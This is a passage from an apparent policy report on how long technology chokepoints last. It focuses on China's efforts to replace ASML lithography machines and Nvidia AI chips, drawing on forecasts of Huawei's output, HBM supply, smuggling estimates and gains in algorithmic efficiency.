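Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues (2021) also looked for patterns across hundreds of sanctions in *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade*. They combined the Global Sanctions Data Base with a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries would normally trade, given how much each trades with everyone else and how much the pair usually trade with each other. The gap between that estimate and their actual trade measures the sanctions' effect. They found large falls in trade while sanctions were in force.

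Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, argue that the usual methods underestimate how much sanctions reduce trade. These methods partly compare newly sanctioned pairs of countries with pairs whose sanctions began earlier or have ended, and whose trade may still be changing as a result. Kwon and colleagues remove such comparisons from data covering 1950 to 2019 and estimate that complete trade sanctions cut trade between the two sides by 58 per cent, about one and a half times the older method's estimate.

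When sanctions lasted six years or less, trade rose above its earlier level once governments lifted them, but after longer sanctions it showed little sign of recovering. Firms that had spent years building other supply lines may have kept using them. Or the longest sanctions may come from the worst disputes, and the hostility may continue after the sanctions end.

These figures measure how much trade a ban stops, not how much harm it does. South Korea's purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, for example, nearly vanished while its total imports stayed level. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) try to measure the harm by modeling what would happen if each of 3,160 pairs of economies stopped trading. They find that if the United States stopped trading with any one of its 79 partners, including China, it would lose proportionally less than that partner.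 But the model covers only the short run, and its 50 industries are too broad to isolate a product like EUV photoresist.

### The cases side by side

| Chokepoint and target | First workaround | Workaround at scale | Loss of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cables, Germany | 1900 | Late 1920s | Late 1920s for cut-offs; later for interception |
| American rockets, Western Europe | 1979 | Mid-1980s | Early 1980s |
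| GPS, China | 2000 | 2020 worldwide | Unknown |
| Web surveillance, foreign users | 1994 | 2016–2018 | Partial |
| Finance, Iran | About 2010 | Mid-2020s, only for oil sold to China | By 2018 for threats; relief still has some value |
| Finance, Russia | 2014 | After 2022, only for trade with China | By February 2022 |
| Finance, China | 2015 | Not reached | Unknown |
| Light rare earths, Japan | About 2013 | Partly, by 2026 | Weakened |
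| Heavy rare earths, Japan | About 2026 | Not reached | Unknown, but a cut-off still hurt in 2026 |
| Hydrogen fluoride, South Korea | 2019 | 2020 | About 2020 |
| EUV photoresist, South Korea | 2019, through Belgium | Not reached outside Japanese firms | Unknown |
| Polyimide, South Korea | Before 2019 | Unclear | Unknown |

The date of the first workaround is a poor guide to when a workaround at scale will follow. The gap between the two was about a year for hydrogen fluoride, about five years for rockets, and more than 20 years for cables and web encryption.

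Twelve cases are too few for statistics, and they are not a fair sample. Historians and journalists write about chokepoints that governments used in a crisis, and a crisis also makes a target look for alternatives. A chokepoint that nobody has tried to exploit may last for decades without anyone studying it. The sample therefore probably makes chokepoints look shorter-lived than they are. The cases also influenced one another, since China built its payment system after watching what happened to Russia.

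The last column is the least reliable. Governments seldom admit giving way to a threat, so most of its dates are judgements based on what happened next. Sometimes the holder eased its restrictions before anyone could find out how long they would have worked. China resumed rare-earth exports in 2010, and Japan eased its photoresist rules within six months.

### What makes a chokepoint last?

Gholz and Hughes propose that the harm from a cut-off depends on how much of the supply the sender controls, how much of world demand comes from the target, and how easily the target can use less. The target's share of demand matters because a very large buyer cannot meet its needs with goods diverted from other buyers. The chip controls look strong on the first two factors, since the United States and its allies control nearly all the most advanced supply and China is a very large customer.

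Those factors matter mostly in the first years. The East Asian cases suggest that, over a longer period, it matters more whether the target's engineers already know how to make the product. Korean firms needed a plant to replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but for EUV photoresist they needed experience they did not have.

An EUV machine is a far harder case, because it contains parts from thousands of suppliers and does not work if any essential part is missing. Suppose 100 of its parts are difficult to make, and a country has a 95 per cent chance of mastering each within five years. If the chances are independent, the probability of mastering all of them in that time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The real odds would be better, since a government can move money and engineers to the parts that are behind and may be able to smuggle in the last few. But success with most of the parts is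 weak evidence of when the whole machine will be ready.

Foreign technology is also harder to replace when it keeps changing. Europe's Ariane rocket only had to reach an orbit that didn't change, and BeiDou had to match a service that was already good enough for most uses, but South Korea's photoresist makers had to match a product that was still changing. A country trying to replace foreign lithography should therefore be able to make older machines well before the newest ones, and control over ordinary chips should weaken long before control over the best AI chips.

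China also kept its hold on rare earths for longer by continuing to sell them cheaply between the two disputes. A country that bans sales of chipmaking machines gives up this advantage.

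## How close is China to replacing foreign lithography?

In most steps of chipmaking, China now has at least one company that could challenge the world's leading equipment makers. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, lithography is the exception. ASML and two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon, make nearly all the world's lithography machines, and only ASML makes EUV machines.

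### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine generates its own light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second inside a vacuum chamber. Each droplet becomes a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source. For years the light was too dim for cheap production, as IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* describes. Splashes of tin inside the machine also delayed mass production, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*.

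Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Some mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto a mask, a reflective plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Others shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. If each mirror reflected 70 per cent of the light, ten of them would pass on only 3 per cent, so the source has to be very bright. Zeiss, in Germany, makes the optics. The set for ASML's newest model has about 65,000 parts and takes a year to build.

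The mask and the wafer move at high speed so the machine can make more chips per hour. The stage that carries the wafer has to position it to within a nanometre, about the width of four silicon atoms, and it checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second. ASML's team in Connecticut makes the mask system, and the Dutch company VDL makes the stage.

Finally, the light changes the photoresist on the wafer so that a chemical bath can wash part of it away, leaving the pattern. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) find in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV photoresist. Even for two older kinds of DUV machine, Chinese producers supply less than 1 per cent of the photoresist.

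To make its own EUV machines, China has to recreate ASML's suppliers as well as the machine itself. Each part has few makers because it took decades to develop and has very few buyers. Zeiss says its latest EUV optics took 25 years of work with ASML. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not use EUV machines in commercial production until 2019, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC had to invest in ASML to keep the work going. ASML forbids its core suppliers to sell EUV parts to anyone else, and it owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics.

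### Finer patterns from older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines and makes its most advanced chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines. These put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print smaller features than dry machines can. A single exposure can't place lines close enough together for an advanced chip, so SMIC prints some of the lines, then exposes the same layer again to print others in the gaps. This technique, called multiple patterning, lets SMIC make "7-nanometre" chips, a generation that TSMC began producing in 2018, while TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips.

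Every extra exposure takes machine time. ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour, so if a layer needs four exposures, the machine can finish that layer on only about 80 wafers an hour. Each exposure must also line up with the one before it, and small errors ruin chips. TrendForce (2025) relayed investors' estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre wafers could cost up to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with a yield (the share of chips that work) as low as 33 per cent. On the worst of those estimates, each working SMIC chip would cost about 3.6 times as much as TSMC's if TSMC's yield were 80 per cent. Yields usually improve with practice, but in June 2026 Low and colleagues wrote that SMIC had apparently still not reached a viable yield at 5 nanometres.

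To expand this production without foreign equipment, China needs its own immersion DUV machines.

### China's own DUV machines

The state-backed company SMEE has been trying to build advanced DUV machines since 2002. Most of its sales have been for packaging, which needs much less precision. A Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year in place. Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei, has moved faster. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine by September 2025, and the Financial Times compared the machine with a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

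In July 2026, Reuters reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the state-owned company Aishengna was making the country's first production machines of this kind. Aishengna has taken in engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

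ASML installs about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Aishengna's output would therefore be about 4 per cent of ASML's in 2026 and 15 per cent in 2027. Even those percentages may overstate how close Aishengna is to ASML, because nobody has published how many wafers its machines expose per hour or how accurately they align them. JP Morgan's analysts point out that a factory needs machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

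Many of the machine's critical parts come from Japan, and delays at the Japanese suppliers limited production to about five machines in 2026. If Japan banned exports of those parts, Aishengna might not be able to build even that many. The machine reduces China's dependence on ASML, but much of that dependence has shifted to Japanese suppliers.

China has progressed much faster in etching machines, which remove material from the wafer, and deposition machines, which add thin films to it, than in lithography. Chinese companies supplied more than 40 per cent of the home market for both in 2025, compared with 18 per cent for lithography, where most of the machines were for older chips or packaging. The memory maker YMTC once bought about half its equipment from American suppliers. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that it is moving towards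 factories with mostly Chinese machines. Some of this progress also helps with multiple patterning, which needs extra etching and deposition.

The export controls probably helped these companies find customers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market at 10–15 per cent before the controls, despite years of state support. That share reached 35 per cent in 2025. After the controls, chipmakers that had avoided domestic machines gave Chinese suppliers the settings and production data from their foreign machines to help the suppliers improve. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT accepted significantly lower yields to keep testing domestic machines. Since the end of 2025, the government has also required at least half the equipment in new factory capacity to be domestic, so Aishengna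 should have customers even if its first machines are poor.

### An EUV machine that has yet to make a chip

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to the report, published in Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), the team finished the machine in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

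The team used parts from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, bought second-hand and sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart lithography parts and try to reassemble them, with a camera on each desk and a bonus for success. Salvaged parts can get a prototype running, but there won't be enough to equip a chip industry. The team had the most difficulty with optics of the kind Zeiss makes.

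Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up, showed an EUV light source in Shanghai in October 2026 and said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. The company's product page describes a low-power source that produces more than 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). A research group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts. ASML's most powerful industrial source produces 600 watts, and ASML has demonstrated 1,000, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. At Langdao's efficiency, a 600-watt source would need a laser of roughly 40,000 watts.

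Langdao's exhibition staff said that mass production of the light source was three to five years away. South Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Both could be right, because the light source is only one part of the machine. One of the specialists, Ahn Jin-ho, thinks China may be publicising its prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon, points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. The Shenzhen prototype is harder to explain by either motive, because the government kept it secret.

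### What ASML can withhold after a sale

Chinese chipmakers spent €8.92 billion on ASML's machines in 2024, which was 41 per cent of the company's system sales. ASML expects China's share to be about 20 per cent in 2026. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A new ban on sales would have little effect on either company until its stockpile ran out.

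A lithography machine needs its maker's support long after delivery. Parts wear out, and the machine drifts out of alignment unless someone recalibrates it. Engineers also need the maker's software to find faults and to correct for small changes in the optics. More than 300 ASML systems operate in China, and IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. They could also strip some machines to repair others, but they would then have fewer working machines.

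The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would use this dependence by banning sales of immersion DUV machines to Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese chipmakers, as well as servicing of the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the US government would apply its own rules to their companies.

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November as a violation of its sovereignty, preferring to decide on licences case by case. It also has ASML to protect. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut its revenue by 14–15 per cent. He also argues that the law would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in making that argument, but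 the growth of Chinese etching and deposition companies since 2022 supports it. As of 8 December, the bill was attached to the annual defence bill and might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

Servicing may be the most useful part of the lithography chokepoint for bargaining. Washington and its allies can no longer threaten to withhold EUV machines because they already do. But they have not yet stopped all servicing of DUV machines, and stopping it would damage China's existing production. The MATCH Act would use up this threat too, without asking China for anything in return.

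### When could China do without ASML?

| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| First workaround | 2026, if Aishengna's machines pass testing in factories | 2028 (Chinese government's target); 2030 (people close to the Shenzhen project) |
| Workaround at scale | 2028–2031 (UBS); 2032–2038 for 7-nanometre chips (Low and colleagues) | After 2036, if at all (UBS and South Korean specialists); 2037–2044 (Low and colleagues) |
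| Loss of leverage | Unknown; the threat to stop servicing remains | Unknown; ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, so only an offer to begin sales remains |

The DUV forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. TrendForce reports that the bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years. Low and colleagues forecast when Chinese machines will make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale, which also requires factories to learn to use the machines well. The EUV dates differ for a similar reason, since a prototype can make a few chips many years before factories can rely on EUV machines for production.

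Low and colleagues base their dates on how long ASML took. They treat the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 as equivalent to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Chipmakers first used EUV for commercial 5-nanometre production in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so the same interval would take China to 2037–2039. A second method counts from the start of each effort. That first 5-nanometre production came 23 years after the founding of an American EUV research consortium in 1997. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, and adding them to 2021, when development became serious, gives 2044.

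Low and colleagues acknowledge that one company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. China knows which approaches failed, so it can skip the work ASML did with xenon before switching to tin. It has hired people who built the original machines, and its state-backed suppliers do not need to expect a profit. Increasingly capable AI could speed up simulation and software. But China's optics and photoresist suppliers are far less experienced than ASML's were, and its chipmakers have less practice with new processes at the frontier. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic and predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. His prediction is compatible with the later dates, because ASML needed 13 years to go from its first demonstration machines to commercial production.

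Commercial EUV production in China therefore looks unlikely before the mid-2030s, unless AI greatly speeds up engineering. An offer of EUV machines could remain valuable to China until then, though probably less so once its own prototype makes chips. The threat to stop servicing could weaken sooner, because Chinese engineers are already learning to repair the machines they have. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need 15 years to build as many as ASML has in China, but its output will presumably grow.

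## How far does China still depend on foreign AI chips?

China designs its own AI chips and makes many of them domestically on older lithography machines. Huawei produces the most, under the name Ascend. Its chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so simply counting chips would overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into equivalents of one Nvidia model, usually the H100, released in 2022, or the B300, which is several times more powerful.

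*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), written testimony to the US Senate, puts American output of AI chips in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. Both figures are forecasts that the Institute for Progress published eight months earlier in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The American figure covers every AI chip that US companies design, including Google's and Amazon's. Nvidia accounts for 4.34 million of the total, assuming that the stock of Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold in 2026. The low figure for Huawei comes from SemiAnalysis, which expected Huawei's output to fall, and the high one from Bloomberg, which expected it to rise.

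Epoch AI has since published a more detailed model, estimating that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each Ascend is much weaker, Huawei's total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar share of computing power on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips.

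| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Compared with | Huawei's output as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | All US designers, 6.89 million | 1–2% |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | Nvidia, 4.34 million | 1.4–3.7% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia, 23 million | just under 4% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million chips | Nvidia | 4% |

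The institute counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s, so its range for Huawei converts to roughly 235,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's estimate. The conversion is rough because a chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many digits are used in each calculation, and newer Nvidia chips gain the most speed in formats with very few digits. In a separate analysis, the Institute for Progress put the American lead in computing power produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, depending on the number format.

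The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute and Epoch AI both rely on SemiAnalysis for China's future memory production, and an error there would affect both. The estimates also focus on Huawei. The institute cites an estimate that China's other designers together added another 50 per cent to Huawei's output in 2025. If that ratio holds in 2026, China's total output that year will be closer to 6 per cent of Nvidia's than to 4 per cent.

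### Yield, memory and software

The institute relays estimates that only 5 to 20 per cent of Ascend processors worked in 2025, compared with a likely 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's. Large processors have the lowest yields because each has more area for a defect to land on. If defects fall at random, the yield Y is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the processor. In an example from Epoch AI, a factory with a 70 per cent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would get only 12 per cent on an AI processor of 800. This probably explains why Huawei made the processors in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, smaller than those in the earlier 910C. Each chip holds two, which shrank from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in the example, that would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent, but it leaves less room for circuits.

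Huawei's main constraint may be something other than low yields. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC's advanced lines could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. The lines also have to make phone chips, but even a modest share of their capacity would be enough for far more than 1.5 million AI chips.

Most of the shortfall comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, before the American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output for the year breaks down by type of memory:

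| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The chips in the first and third rows are all Ascend 950s, each worth about half an H100. Together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s, so a little over half of Huawei's computing power in 2026 may use Chinese memory. The computing power of these chips is about 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

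Slower memory also limits which tasks a chip does well. To answer a question, a model first processes the whole prompt, which takes mostly arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, fetching its stored data from memory for each piece. Huawei sells the version with slower memory for processing prompts and saves its scarce HBM for generating answers.

Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM may prove too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping some from a source it had not named. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Huawei's next flagship chip will run largely on South Korean memory and that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own. An anonymous Shenzhen broker said that the price of one recent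 type of HBM had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei's own prices have also jumped. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) puts the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory at more than $37,000, up 20 to 50 per cent in two months.

That price weakens the argument that customers can make up for Huawei's weaker chips by buying more of them. Epoch AI had assumed that the Huawei chip cost $20,000, in which case Nvidia's B300 gave about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. With the Huawei chip at $37,000, the B300 gives more than six times as much.

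Huawei also plans to present its own HBM design, with twice as many data connections per unit area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A good design would help, but the immediate problem is making enough memory of any design.

China's HBM production should grow quickly from this low base. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, because Nvidia's processors are improving faster and will do much more arithmetic per unit of memory. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

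Software also widens the gap. Developers have spent years adapting their programs to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature, so customers get less of an Ascend chip's theoretical speed. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Software may be the easiest of the three limits to overcome, because Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to work with CANN, and each problem they report helps Huawei improve it.

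### Which Chinese models use Chinese chips?

Developers build a model in two stages. In *pre-training*, which needs the most computing power, the model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. In *post-training*, developers refine its behaviour, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. Running the finished model for users is called *inference*. In June, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that Chinese chips were widely used for inference but that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them.

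DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips. Huawei said that its chips had done some of the training, but did not say which stage (The Jakarta Post, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, 2026). In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's largest model with 1,000 Ascend chips (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). Feng, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026), noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

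Several developers have since reported doing more of the work on Chinese chips. Chi and Xu (2026) list three of the models below in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The iFlytek example comes from People's Daily's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Reported use of Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
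| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Inference, post-training and possibly other training |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | All training, on about 50,000 chips |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | All training and inference, on 8,192 Ascend chips |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training |
| Spark-X2.6 | iFlytek | Inference on a 10,000-chip cluster; development on "fully domestic" computing |

LongCat-2.0 is the most impressive of these training runs, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether it was plausible. A common approximation for the calculation needed to train a model is

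$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) that are active at a time and D is the quantity of training data, measured in tokens, or fragments of text. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, and it learned from more than 35 trillion tokens. That gives about 10²⁵ operations, which 50,000 of Huawei's older chips could complete in around 33 days. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that Meituan's account is consistent, although the company has not said how long training took or how often the chips failed.

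LongCat shows that China can train a large model without Nvidia chips, but LongCat performs well below the best American models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Training has to continually combine the work of thousands of chips, so one slow or broken chip delays the rest. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of three to five recent Ascends in inference, but eight to ten in training. A cluster of 50,000 Ascends could train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five.

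Chinese chips have therefore become a practical substitute for foreign ones in much everyday use. A first workaround exists for training, but it is expensive, and the strongest developers avoid it when they can.

### Smuggled chips, and chips already delivered

Foreign chips still provide much of China's AI computing power, and many arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of the country's AI computing power.

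Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips had been smuggled into China. It added up the quantities in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how many chips each sold. The two methods gave similar totals, about 530,000 and 700,000. Neither is precise, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

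A ChinaTalk analyst earlier estimated the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The estimate started from CNAS's figures for 2024, which also influenced Epoch AI's count of dealers, so it provides only limited independent support.

Smuggling can weaken a ban without making it ineffective. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

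A chip, unlike a lithography machine, can run for years without its maker's help, and Washington can't take it back once it is in a Chinese data centre. A new ban, or an offer to lift one, can only change how fast China's stock of foreign chips grows.

A cut-off of foreign chips would hurt China less at first than later. China's AI computing capacity grew 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to Chi and Xu. At that rate, the chips now in China would make up only about 40 per cent of its capacity a year later. A cut-off would block the foreign chips in the other 60 per cent, so its effect would grow over a year or two as old chips failed and competitors bought better ones.

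ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries and could therefore lose access to.

### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that the controls pushed China into building its own industry. They can point to the rise in Chinese firms' research spending that Clayton and colleagues found, and to the customers that Chinese equipment makers gained after 2022. In 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the Chinese memory maker CXMT, though a general shortage of memory gave it another reason to sign.

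Chinese suppliers have taken a large part of the home market. In 2024, China legally imported about one million Nvidia chips, while Huawei made 200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, Chinese companies held 41 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia held 55 per cent, down from the 95 per cent it claimed for 2022.

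Supporters of the export controls argue that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. Feith points out that it built strong industries in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production was under way years before the current AI boom. The Chinese government also creates demand for domestic chips. In 2025 it stopped companies from buying some of the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow, and the Institute for Progress expects such measures to continue whatever the United States does.

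These facts show that China wanted its own chips before 2022, but the equipment makers' sudden gains suggest that it would have spent less and moved more slowly without the controls.

Huawei's history suggests that the controls set back its AI chips but helped Chinese chip factories. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on technology policy, says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip. TSMC made the chip, but the United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei produced no AI chips after that until 2024, when it released a substantially worse one. China already had the design skills, so the controls set its chips back by taking away access to the best factory. They also gave Chinese factories a large customer that had no other supplier.

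Both sides can therefore be right, because China can spend more on research without producing better chips or more of them. The controls probably increased China's effort while making it harder to produce good chips in large numbers. The second effect dominates over a few years, but it is less clear which will dominate over 15 years.

Supporters add that the gap in quantity is widening. On the Council on Foreign Relations' assumptions, Huawei's output falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, even though Huawei makes five times as many chips. McGuire also wrote that analysis, so it does not independently confirm what he told ChinaTalk.

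Huawei's total output is falling behind Nvidia's, largely because Huawei is using up its stockpile of foreign memory. But its output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part of its production that replaces foreign technology, is slowly catching up from almost nothing. By Epoch AI's figures, that output was about 200 times smaller than Nvidia's in 2026 and should be about 100 times smaller in 2028.

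The 25-fold gap between the computing power Nvidia and Huawei produce also matters more for denial, which aims to keep China weaker, than for leverage. The force of a threat depends more on how much of China's own need foreign suppliers meet, and market shares suggest that this has fallen sharply since 2022. But those shares come from a market in which buyers cannot get all the chips they want. A company that bought four Chinese chips and six from Nvidia might have preferred 50 from Nvidia. Unlimited access could still be worth a great deal to such a company, even though it has learned to survive without it.

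### Does efficiency make chips matter less?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation, by improving the design of models, the training data and the methods of training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this *algorithmic efficiency* improves about sixfold a year. If a certain ability takes C₀ operations to train today, then after t years it takes

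$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$$

A model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The two-year figure is well below what Meituan seems to have used for LongCat. A chip ban therefore can't keep a given level of ability from China for long, provided Chinese developers learn the better methods.

Suppose an American developer has R times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and both expand theirs by a factor g each year. The Chinese developer reaches the American's present level after

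$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (6g)}$$

| American advantage (R) | Delay if neither adds chips (g = 1) | Delay if both grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 25 times | 22 months | 14 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 20 months |

The second column of delays uses the recent growth of China's computing capacity. The calculation generously assumes that the Chinese developer gets every improvement at the same time as the American one, and the sixfold rate is uncertain. But it shows why an enormous lead in chips may mean a lead of only one or two years in ability.

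Using a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. The fall reflects both cheaper hardware and better methods. China can therefore use a limited supply of weak chips to serve many more users each year at the same quality.

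The best models may need less computation to train than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of the American developer Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Kimi K3 used 2.4 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of that. At the speed they give for 50,000 Ascend chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 200 days, which is slow but feasible for a determined developer.

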